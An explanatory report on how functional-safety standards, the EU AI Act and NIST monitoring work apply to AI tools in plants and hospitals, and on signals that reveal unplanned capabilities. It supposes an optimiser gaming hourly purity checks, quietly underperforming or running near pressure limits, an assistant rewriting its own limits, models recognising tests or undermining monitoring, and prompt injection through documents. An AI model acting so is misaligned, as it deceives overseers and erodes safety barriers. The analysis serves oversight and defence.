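A shut-off valve normally stays open, so it can stick without anyone knowing. Engineers therefore carry out proof tests, which the instrument maker PR electronics describes as a way to identify hidden failures. If such faults occur at a rate λ and engineers test the valve at intervals of *T*, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

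PFD ≈ λ*T*/2,

because a fault that starts at a random moment stays hidden for half an interval on average. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0088, which is within SIL 2.

Plants have no routine test for whether a controller has gained a new capability, although a proof test can reveal that a valve can no longer close.

### Why learned components fit poorly

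The SIL figures cover random hardware failures. As itemis explains, nobody can put a meaningful probability on a fault in the specification or the software, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how developers work. An unplanned ability in a model is like a software fault in this respect, because every copy of the model has it from the start.

According to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and is safe "across all functionality". This is stricter than anything in medical device or bank supervision because it requires evidence about everything the software does, not just its declared task. A developer could provide that evidence for a few hundred lines of shutdown logic, but nobody can list all the functions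 to check in a neural network.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), examines the mismatch in detail. Developers build learned components more from data than from a specification, so testers have less to check them against. Tests can also cover only a small part of what a component might encounter. If the model keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers checked. Some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

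TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess class I with existing safety standards. Class II requires extra methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes a draft scope for the third edition of IEC 61508. The draft covers class I software, and class II software if it also meets a new specification, TS 22440. It does not cover class III algorithms, which would presumably include a large language model.

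These rules are almost in force. IEC closed the vote on the third edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists publication as expected in early 2027. TS 22440 seems further behind, since the part with worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it in April 2026.

For now, the safest place for a learned model is outside the safety system. An unplanned ability there cannot stop the shutdown function from working, provided the model and the shutdown function are really separate. But the functional safety standards then cover the model itself much less closely.

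### Where plants use AI

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published joint advice titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice lists established and potential uses of AI in these systems. Predictive models typically work close to the equipment, for example detecting early signs of a fault. Language models typically work in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

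One of the best-documented cases of AI in direct control comes from ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. The automation company Yokogawa trained a controller to do this using reinforcement learning, the same general method used to train the pricing algorithms that learned to collude. In early 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after a field test of almost a year.

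The controller has run for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa. In its first year it cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. Engineers had trained it on a simulator, and trained it further if they found its behaviour hard to explain. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the accepted ones by hand. This gave people a better chance to notice odd behaviour than they get with most hospital tools, because they compared each recommendation with their own judgement before it took effect. But the review could reveal only how the controller behaved in the conditions of those six months.

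The ENEOS controller probably has few hidden general capabilities. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) describes it as a lightweight program that learns a control strategy in about 30 trials, and mentions other uses in managing steam and shortening food fermentation. The controller has no obvious source of language or general knowledge.

Some assistants based on language models, by contrast, answer operators' questions from manuals and maintenance records. Others write code for programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run control loops. Siemens sells one such assistant, Industrial Copilot, and announced in 2024 that thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering would introduce it worldwide from 2025.

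### What a plant records

CISA recommends that plants list all their AI components and log each one's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. A plant that did this thoroughly might have the records in the middle column of the table. The last column gives examples of what those records would still leave out.

| Tool | What the plant could record | What the records would leave out |
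|---|---|---|
| Valve optimiser | Sensor readings, valve settings, alarms, steam use | What else the model has learned about the process |
| Fault predictor | Sensor readings, predicted failures, later repairs | What else the model could infer from the same readings |
| Operator assistant | Questions, answers, documents opened, network traffic | Answers to questions nobody asked, and why an operator followed the advice |
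| Code generator | Requests, generated code, test results | Other programs it could write, and code that engineers copied without recording its source |

Plants mostly use such records to measure performance. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a life cycle for Yokogawa's controllers that starts with two years of process history and includes an automatic performance report. For the Japanese plant, it highlights results on liquid level, heat recovery and how well the controller handled disturbances.

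CISA's own example has the same emphasis. A fictional company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its criteria for success are a 25% fall in downtime, a 15% fall in maintenance costs and a 10% rise in equipment effectiveness, none of which depends on what else the model can do.

Some measures in the guidance could reveal more. Under the guidance, vendors should tell customers if they discover signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which could cover an unplanned ability even if nobody has been hurt. Plants should regularly evaluate a system's functions with adversarial tests and ask for contracts that explicitly describe its AI features. CISA also warns that without openness from the vendor, a plant may not know about functions that make external connections or change engineering workflows. But these measures are voluntary. The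 tests also focus on security weaknesses, so a tester might never ask a maintenance model to write controller code.

### Watching the network

Industrial networks are unusually easy to monitor because most of their traffic is repetitive. Engineers following IEC 62443, the main family of industrial cybersecurity standards, divide a plant into zones and control the connections between them. Anomaly detection software can learn which machines normally exchange data, in what format and how often, and raise an alert when these patterns change.

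Suppose an operator assistant reads temperatures from the plant's database every minute. If it tried to connect to a controller for the first time, the monitoring software would probably detect the attempt within seconds. The software would not detect a change if the vendor replaced the assistant's model with a far more capable one that read the same temperatures every minute. The stability index in banking has the same weakness.

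IEC 62443 also includes a principle of least functionality, which means disabling functions, ports and services that a system doesn't need. This works for ordinary software, where an engineer can switch off a controller's unused web server, but a language model has no setting that turns off its ability to write code.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's occupational safety institute. It will require outside assessment for six higher-risk categories, according to a European Parliament summary. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with built-in systems that behave this way and ensure safety functions.

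The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether it means only models that keep learning in service or also the far more common models that finished learning before release. Under the narrower reading, a model that no longer learns would not need outside assessment under these categories, whatever unplanned abilities it had, but under the wider reading almost any learned safety component would need it. An optimiser that only saves steam performs no safety function, so it would fall outside these categories under either reading.

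The regulation also bars the control systems of self-evolving machinery from making it act beyond its defined task and movement space. This limits actions, so a maker could comply without finding out what else the model can do. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), people who modify machinery will have to assess the risks. That could give a factory a reason to re-examine a tool after retraining, though whether retraining alone counts as a modification will probably depend on how much it affects safety.

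### A valve limited to between 20% and 60%

Suppose a plant installs an optimiser that sets the steam valve on the column every 15 minutes. A few lines of ordinary code outside the model limit the valve to between 20% and 60% open. If the model requests *u*, the valve receives

*v* = min(60, max(20, *u*)).

Even in whole percentages, that leaves 41 possible settings for each of the 96 decisions a day, or 41⁹⁶ ≈ 10¹⁵⁵ possible daily sequences. Most would be obviously bad ways to run a column. But the limits apply to each setting separately and barely restrict the sequence, so a model with more skill than anyone realised would have plenty of room to use it.

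The harm could be as mundane as wasted steam. Suppose steam use is proportional to how far the valve is open, operators used to average 50%, and the best setting is 40%. An optimiser that averaged 44% would save 12%, and the plant's managers would probably be pleased. Nobody would know that it could have saved 20%. The performance report would be the same whether the optimiser hadn't learned to find the better setting or could find it but didn't use it.

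More worryingly, the optimiser could learn when the plant checks its product. If an analyser measures purity once an hour, the optimiser could increase the steam shortly before each measurement and reduce it in between, much as Volkswagen's software changed how its cars ran during emissions tests. It could learn this from the hourly pattern if its training rewarded pure samples and low steam use. A sample from the storage tank, where the whole hour's output mixes, could reveal the lower purity between measurements.

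The optimiser could also save energy by running closer to the pressure limit. The expected rate of accidents is roughly the rate at which the process needs the safety function, *D*, multiplied by the chance that the function fails:

accident rate ≈ *D* × PFD.

With the PFD of 0.0088 from the earlier example and one emergency every ten years, the plant could expect an accident about once every 1,140 years. If the optimiser caused an emergency every year, the plant could expect one about every 114 years, ten times as often. Each shutdown would still look like the safety system working as designed.

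| What the optimiser does | Effect of the valve limits | Response of the safety system | What the reports show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests 85% | Valve stops at 60% | None, unless pressure reaches 8 bar | A setting of 60% |
| Averages 44% instead of 40% | None | None | A 12% saving |
| Saves steam between purity checks | None | None | Pure product and low steam use |
| Runs close to the pressure limit | None | Steam shut-off at 8 bar | Good output with occasional shutdowns |

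Two small changes to the records would help. The plant could log the valve setting the model outputs as well as the valve's actual setting, because repeated outputs of 85% are a sign of unexpected behaviour that the limits otherwise hide. It could also track how often the process approaches a shutdown. With one shutdown a year, it might take several years to be confident that the rate had risen, but near misses are more common and would reveal an increase sooner.

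None of these behaviours requires broad competence, and a small controller could learn all of them. A general model that received only pressures and temperatures would have little use for its knowledge of law or poetry. General competence would mainly help the optimiser find subtler strategies, especially if it also had maintenance schedules or the times of purity checks.

### The argument for bounding actions

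Some engineers would respond that the plant doesn't need to know what the model can do. Let *A* be the set of actions that the limits allow and *S*(*x*) the set of actions that are safe when the plant is in state *x*. If

*A* ⊆ *S*(*x*) for every state *x*,

then the model can only choose safe actions. The formula doesn't mention the model at all, so the result holds for a scorecard, a language model or a random number generator. It also holds if the model can recognise tests, because the limits apply during tests and ordinary operation alike. By contrast, a search for hidden abilities can always miss one.

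Engineering practice already relies on this idea. The scope of TR 5469 includes conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page lists the same arrangement in the planned requirements of TS 22440. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which deals mainly with cars, proposes pairing a hard-to-verify AI component with a simpler, verifiable monitor and a verified way to reach a safe state. A manager at the Japanese plant told Yokogawa's users' conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", according to Control Global. Rule-based limits constrain the plant's controller, the original alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operations) remain active, and operators can switch the controller off.

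For a tool that controls one valve, I find no good reason to prefer a search for latent abilities to well-chosen limits.

 The limits are cheaper, they work continuously, and engineers can test them without understanding the model.

The difficulty is showing that every allowed action is safe in every state. A valve setting of 60% may be safe on a normal day but dangerous when the cooling water fails. Limits on individual valves can also allow unsafe combinations. If the column is safe only when two valve settings add up to 100% or less, a 60% limit on each still allows a total of 120%. An independent pressure shutdown covers much of this gap because it responds to the state of the column rather than the valve settings.

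Functional safety is mainly about injury and damage to health or the environment, so the safe set can include operation that wastes steam or makes impure product. After two good years, a manager may also want to widen the limits to 10% and 80%, and it would then be useful to know how the optimiser achieved its results.

### Assistants that advise people and write code

The argument is much weaker for assistants, because engineers cannot set minimum and maximum values for written advice. Suppose an operator asks an assistant why a pressure alarm keeps sounding, and the assistant replies that the sensor is faulty and the operator can ignore the alarm. Even though the assistant has read-only access, an operator who follows this advice disables one of the plant's layers of protection.

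CISA recommends keeping people involved in decisions and concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". But it warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may overlook safety problems that the AI misses, and may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A more capable assistant could make this worse, because operators would have less reason to question advice that is usually right. The shutdown system would still protect the column from excess pressure, but it wouldn't prevent a poor maintenance decision that ruins a pump six months later.

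Someone could also attack an assistant through the documents it reads, for example by hiding instructions in a supplier's manual, which is known as prompt injection. An assistant that can only search text would have few ways to carry out those instructions. One that can also send email or open work orders has many more, so its unplanned abilities matter more with each connection. Limiting network access is a strong defence. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access back in. With a truly one-way link, even a very capable model could not send a command to a valve, though a person could still pass its advice to the control room.

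Engineering software is the hardest case because it can change the limits. The 60% maximum is a number in a program, and an assistant with permission to edit that program could change the maximum to 80% while tidying up the code. The optimiser would then have a wider range without any change to its own model. The bounding argument assumes that *A* is fixed, so it fails if the tool, or another tool in the same plant, can rewrite *A*.

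In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the workstation that engineers used to program its safety controllers, and installed malware to reprogram them. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. No AI was involved, but the case shows that a separate safety system can still be compromised through the computers that can change it.

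The new edition of IEC 61508 should help with code generators. According to IEC, its software part adds requirements for offline support tools and for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change). Regression tests would catch generated code that broke the 8-bar shutdown, but they would be less likely to catch an extra function that doesn't change any tested behaviour. An engineer would therefore also need to compare the new program with the old one line by line and find out why each change was made.

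A plant can make that review easier by giving the assistant no access to the safety controllers and requiring a person to install any change to the control limits. It should also test the assistant in a copy of the engineering environment with out-of-scope requests, such as raising a limit or disabling an alarm. The limits the plant needs depend on what an assistant with this much access is able and willing to do.

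## Does any law require someone to look?

No EU or American rule for tools in hospitals, banks or factories seems to require anyone to search a deployed tool for abilities outside its intended purpose. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them for serious risks, and it will require suppliers of "high-risk" tools to monitor them in use. But the testing doesn't cover the tools that other companies build on those models, and the monitoring mainly checks whether a tool still meets its legal requirements.

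Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. Suppose a supplier fine-tunes a general language model with eight billion parameters on 50,000 emergency department notes, then sells a hospital a tool that turns a nurse's dictation into a triage note. Months later, a nurse finds that the tool will also rank patients by urgency, suggest drug doses and write computer code.

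### Duties of the model's developer

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler indicative test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) and it can generate either language or text-prompted images or video. The test allows exceptions both ways, so a smaller model still counts if it turns out to be general.

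A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens it learns from. If the supplier's base model learned from 15 trillion tokens, *C* is about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the threshold. Its developer must therefore document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can enforce such duties with fines from August 2026. However, developers that release a model under a genuinely free and open licence are generally exempt from this documentation duty, so a supplier that downloads an open model may get only what the developer chose to publish.

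The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could have a significant effect across the EU. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests. This is the Act's clearest duty to look for unadvertised abilities, but the supplier's base model falls below the threshold by a factor of about 14. Even if the model were large enough, its developer would be looking for EU-wide dangers and would have little reason to check whether a particular triage tool can suggest doses.

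### When a fine-tuner takes over

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation of the original training. Since *N* stays the same, it cancels out:

*C*′/*C* ≈ *D*′/*D*,

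where *C*′ and *D*′ are the computation and tokens used in fine-tuning. If each note has 1,000 tokens and the supplier goes through the set three times, *D*′ is 150 million, or 0.001% of the original 15 trillion. Reaching a third would take five trillion tokens, the equivalent of five billion notes.

A supplier that can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of 10²³ FLOP as the threshold, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. The fine-tuning in this example took about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the lower threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion.

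The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes, since training on as few as ten harmful examples undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the computation threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle treat a small modification with a large effect as a new model, but someone would first have to measure the effect. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes judging modifications by changes in behaviour. That would fit the rule's purpose much better, but it would require tests before and after every modification.

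Even a supplier that crossed the threshold would mostly have to document its changes and new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. It would have to test the model adversarially only if the modified model had systemic risk. The law firm Orrick's article *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that it isn't always clear whether the original developer, the modifier or both must comply, and suggests ways to address this in contracts.

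### The purpose the supplier declares

The supplier is the provider of the finished tool, regardless of who is responsible for the model. Its duties depend on whether the tool is high-risk. A tool can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, as it does credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that needs third-party assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product.

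Under the EU AI Act, a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency is high-risk, while one that only tidies dictation probably isn't, even if both contain the same model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 on classifying tools. Under the draft, the provider sets a tool's intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the provider presents the tool as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the tool counts as high-risk.

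This stops suppliers from avoiding the rules with a vague description, but it also gives them a reason to write a narrow one. A supplier can write that the tool is for formatting notes and not for assigning urgency, and probably stay outside the high-risk rules, even though the model can still assign urgency.

### Monitoring a high-risk tool

Suppose the supplier instead sells the tool to rank patients. Once the high-risk rules apply, the supplier must assess the risks of the intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. The supplier can easily foresee that a busy nurse will ask a language tool about a dose, especially after customers got delivery and car-sales chatbots to write poems and code. It should therefore test how its tool responds to such requests.

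Foreseeable misuse is the strongest argument in the Act for out-of-scope probes. But it covers only uses that somebody can predict, and only their risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A supplier that doesn't know its image classifier can recognise race, for example, might not think to assess how a hospital could misuse that ability.

The Act also requires providers to design high-risk tools so that the people overseeing them can detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A surprising ability could well count as unexpected performance. But this duty helps people supervise ordinary use, and doesn't require anyone to try the tool on other tasks.

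After a tool's release, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, so that they can evaluate whether it still meets the high-risk requirements. This wording comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The duty goes further than waiting for complaints, which medical device surveillance largely relies on.

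Article 72 doesn't clearly require a supplier to search the hospital's logs for signs that nurses are asking for doses, and one that checked the accuracy of its urgency rankings every month could reasonably believe it had complied. The article could be read more broadly, because risk management is among the requirements that monitoring must cover, and providers must use monitoring data to look for further risks. If the logs did show nurses asking for doses, the supplier would have to take that into account.

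#### The monitoring template

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a detailed, binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, which could have settled what monitoring must include. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to do so. Providers still need a monitoring plan, but the Commission now has to publish only guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. According to a Council of the EU document, the original proposal to drop the harmonised plan was meant to provide flexibility.

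Flexibility makes sense because a scan classifier is so different from a language tool. It also means no binding template will require every provider of a high-risk tool to run out-of-scope probes. The Commission could still recommend these probes in its guidance, which would be an easy improvement because it wouldn't need another change to the law.

#### The postponed dates

The omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, so the Commission must add similar requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

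The omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 72 and the rules on incident reports, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* treats them as applicable since 2 August 2026, at least for AI in regulated products. That may be formally correct, but it is hard to see what a supplier would do in practice, since neither the rules that classify tools as high-risk nor the requirements that monitoring is meant to check apply yet.

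Tools already on the market are exempt for longer. If the supplier lawfully sells the first copy before the relevant date, it can keep selling copies of that tool without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Replacing the base model would presumably count as a significant change, but discovering what the existing model can do would not, because the design stays the same.

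### When the hospital becomes the provider

Like other deployers, the hospital must follow a high-risk tool's instructions when using and monitoring it, and pass relevant information to the supplier. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer also takes on the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk tool, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another tool in a way that makes that tool high-risk.

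If the hospital's managers hear what the nurse has found and tell staff to rank patients with the note-tidying tool, the hospital has probably changed the tool's purpose. That would make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, with the testing, documentation and monitoring duties that involves. If one nurse quietly does the same thing, it is much less clear that the hospital has changed the tool's purpose.

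A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Discovering an ability in an unchanged model does not count as a modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank study, reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

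When the hospital does become the provider, the original supplier must help it. The omnibus specifies that this help includes relevant documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". A supplier that never looked for extra abilities would have little to pass on. A supplier can also avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody should turn its tool into a high-risk one. If that statement is in the instructions, it could also keep the tool out of the high-risk class, and the supplier would not have to help a hospital that ignored it.

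### Incidents

Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk tools normally have up to 15 days to report one. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches, because device law already covers injuries.

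The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes early detection of risks as one aim of incident reports. A report may prevent later injuries, but the duty to report begins only after the first one.

The table applies the rules to the nurse's discoveries, assuming that the high-risk duties are in force.

| What happens | Tool sold only to tidy notes | Tool sold to rank patients |
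|---|---|---|
| A nurse finds that it suggests doses | No clear duty under the Act | The hospital may have to tell the supplier, which should assess the risk of misuse |
| The hospital tells staff to rank patients with it | The hospital probably becomes the provider of a high-risk tool | No change, since this is the declared purpose |
| The hospital tells staff to rely on its doses | The hospital may become the provider of a high-risk medical device | The hospital probably becomes the provider, because it has changed the purpose |
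| A nurse follows a wrong dose and it seriously harms a patient | No report under Article 73, though other laws may apply | The supplier reports, under Article 73 or device law |
| A nurse finds that it writes code | No clear duty under the Act | Probably no duty, unless this creates a risk to patients or their rights |

### A ban based on what a system can do

One rule in the omnibus does depend directly on capability. From 2 December 2026, it bans certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any other system whose design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them.

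A company that sells an image generator for designing hospital leaflets therefore has a strong reason to test for an ability it never wanted the generator to have. Legislators could write this rule because they could name the ability, and because using it is harmful in almost any setting. A similar rule about general competence would be much harder to write, because general competence is not a single ability that anyone could name.

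### What NIST found about monitoring

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The banking guidance SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, and the FDA has so far set out its ideas for monitoring it only in a discussion paper. The March 2026 study of monitoring by Rao and colleagues at NIST creates no duties either, but it is a useful guide to what experts think monitoring should cover.

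Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers and drafted categories of monitoring, partly by asking three language models for suggestions. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 people, including model developers, deployers and independent evaluators. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme and revised the categories. Meanwhile, they expanded the literature review to 87 papers.

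The table lists the six categories. The last column is a judgement about the note-tidying tool and not part of the study.

| Category | What it checks | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Errors in the notes |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Unusual computing use, if staff give it other tasks |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Nurses asking about doses |
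| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | Code-writing, if a tester asks for it |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Use that breaks the supplier's terms |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Very little at one hospital |

None of the categories is specifically about newly found abilities. Functionality includes measuring "capabilities", but the problems Rao and colleagues list under it concern performance, such as setting baselines, detecting drift and finding reliable correct answers for comparison. An unexpected ability has no baseline against which to measure drift.

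Workshop participants did raise unexpected abilities under security. They asked how to monitor emerging capabilities "with security implications" and gave the example of a model that tries to undermine its own monitoring. That matters a great deal for a powerful agent, but a tool that openly gives a nurse a plausible dose is not deceiving or attacking anyone. A hospital that discovered this ability could easily leave it out of its security monitoring.

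The broader gaps help explain why a hospital would struggle even if it wanted to look. Participants described a lack of trusted standards, poor access to information about models, and weak arrangements for sharing monitoring results. They did not agree on who should do the monitoring or how often. Some also pointed to weak incentives, since customers may not pay for monitoring and companies have reasons not to publish unflattering results. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the study, also lists underexplored methods for detecting deceptive behaviour as a gap.

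The study can't show how common these problems are, because its participants were not a representative sample and the researchers collected opinions without measuring how organisations monitor their tools. It focuses on generative AI, so it is more relevant to the triage-note tool than to a stroke classifier.

### An ability that has harmed nobody

Legal duties mostly begin when a tool causes harm, when someone changes it or its purpose, or when evidence suggests that it no longer meets its requirements. If a nurse finds that the note tool can suggest doses, tries it twice and does nothing more, none of these has happened. The hospital doesn't have to record the discovery, and the supplier may never hear of it. Another hospital with the same tool might not learn about the ability until a patient has received the wrong dose.

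One remedy would be to require providers to run a set of tests for abilities outside a tool's purpose, at release and after every update, and to let staff report surprising abilities without waiting for an injury. One objection is that a language model can do so many things outside its purpose that regulators would receive too many reports of harmless abilities, such as writing poems or recipes.

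A narrower rule could avoid this by covering only abilities that would put the tool in a higher risk class if somebody used them. It would cover ranking emergency patients, for example, but not writing a poem. Suppliers already have to know the legal boundaries between risk classes to classify their tools, so they could use the same boundaries to decide what to test. The rule would still miss dangerous abilities that nobody has listed, including the ability to recognise a test.

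## Which signs in a tool's behaviour would reveal broader competence?

The best sign of broader competence visible from outside a model is a correct answer to a question the tool's maker never meant it to answer. Somebody usually has to ask that question on purpose. Other signs, such as a change in speed or an unexpected network request, are mostly reasons to examine the tool more closely. Waiting for user reports is unlikely to work if the odd behaviour is rare.

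The table lists seven signals that people can collect without seeing inside the model.

| Signal | What it measures | What would trigger it | Likely false alarms | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope probes | Ability at an unrelated task | Correct answers well above guessing | Questions whose answers the model has memorised | Anyone who can send test inputs |
| Correct answers without the needed input | Use of an unintended route to the answer | Accuracy above guessing after someone removes the scan or text | Clues in the wording or the image border | Buyer, maker or regulator |
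| Success on tasks missing from the training data | Ability to generalise | Good results on a new kind of case | Training data that covered the task after all | Mainly the maker |
| Output length, delay and computing use | How much work the software does | A lasting shift on the same inputs | Busy servers, new hardware | Buyer, from logs and bills |
| Requests for unneeded tools or data | What the tool tries to reach | A new connection or permission request | Updates, new features, staff mistakes | The buyer's IT department |
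| Mentions of testing or deployment | References to the tool's own situation | A remark that a case looks artificial | Ordinary uses of the word "test" | Whoever stores the full text, often the supplier |
| Different behaviour in tests and in service | Whether test results carry over | A gap too large for chance | Different patients or customers | A buyer with confirmed outcomes |

### Questions outside the tool's job

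It is easy to test a tool that writes text, such as the discharge summariser, with requests outside its intended task. The hospital should count correct answers, failed attempts and refusals separately, because a refusal is little evidence of whether the tool could have answered.

*OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models set up for one job refuse unrelated requests, and none did so reliably. This is a safety problem, but it helps testers because most tools will try to answer. Adding reminders to the prompt made the models refuse much more often, so a supplier could make its tool look narrower without changing the model.

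A tool that can only return a category is harder to probe, but a tester could still send the complaint sorter 20 letters with instructions such as "If 17 × 23 is 391, file this under fees; otherwise, file it under fraud," using false sums in half of them. A sorter that picked between the two categories at random would file all 20 correctly about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰). If the sorter ignores the instructions and files the letters by their general tone, the bank learns nothing about its arithmetic. If it follows them correctly, the bank learns that the sorter can check sums and that customers can steer it by what they write.

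The equivalent test for the stroke detector uses scans that show other conditions. Suppose it sends alerts for 60 of 200 patients with a tumour but no blocked artery, and for 20 of 200 healthy patients. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the model is responding to something in the tumour scans. It may still not recognise tumours, because a tumour can press on blood vessels and make them look blocked. Comparing alert rates for tumours that do and don't touch a vessel would help show which explanation is right.

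The most convincing probes are tasks missing from the training data. A buyer rarely knows what the data contained, but can invent a new task. If a bank makes up a rule today, such as filing any letter that mentions a bird under "other", its letter-sorting tool cannot have learned that rule in training. Applying the rule correctly would show that the tool can follow new instructions, which a classifier trained only on labelled letters should not be able to do.

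### Answers without the necessary input

If a tool gives the right answer after someone has removed the information it supposedly needs, it must be getting the answer some other way. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images, using the ratio

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images.

Without the images, leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They often described an image that wasn't there and reasoned from the description. In every combination of model and test, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them.

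These models do have knowledge beyond reading images, but much of their accuracy without the image comes from clues in the questions. *MedQA-MM* (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on six sets of medical questions. Average accuracy was 62.63% with everything included, 53.96% without the image and 29.71% with only the answer options. Removing clues, such as a correct answer that was noticeably longer than the others, lowered accuracy by 6.58 percentage points. The researchers also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which accuracy without the image was only 5.21%.

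Removing an input can also hide an ability. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the pictures from 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. Most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often declined to answer, so its low score is not evidence that it knew less than the others.

A hospital could run a simple version of this test on the stroke detector by blacking out only the brain in each scan. If the alerts still distinguished stroke patients from others, the network would be using something else in the image, such as the scanner's markings. For a discharge summariser, the hospital could remove the blood results from a patient's file and check whether they appear in the summary anyway. A wrong value would mean the model had made it up. A correct and unusual value might mean the tool can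 reach records it isn't supposed to use, unless a nurse had copied the value into another note.

### Traces in ordinary use

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so a longer answer takes longer. If the sorter's supplier switched to a model that generates 500 tokens of hidden reasoning at 100 tokens a second before choosing a category, each letter would take five seconds longer. The bank would see the delay in its logs, and probably a higher bill, even though the displayed category looked the same. An image network normally performs the same calculations on every scan of a given size, so a change in its delay would suggest new hardware or software rather than a newly found ability.

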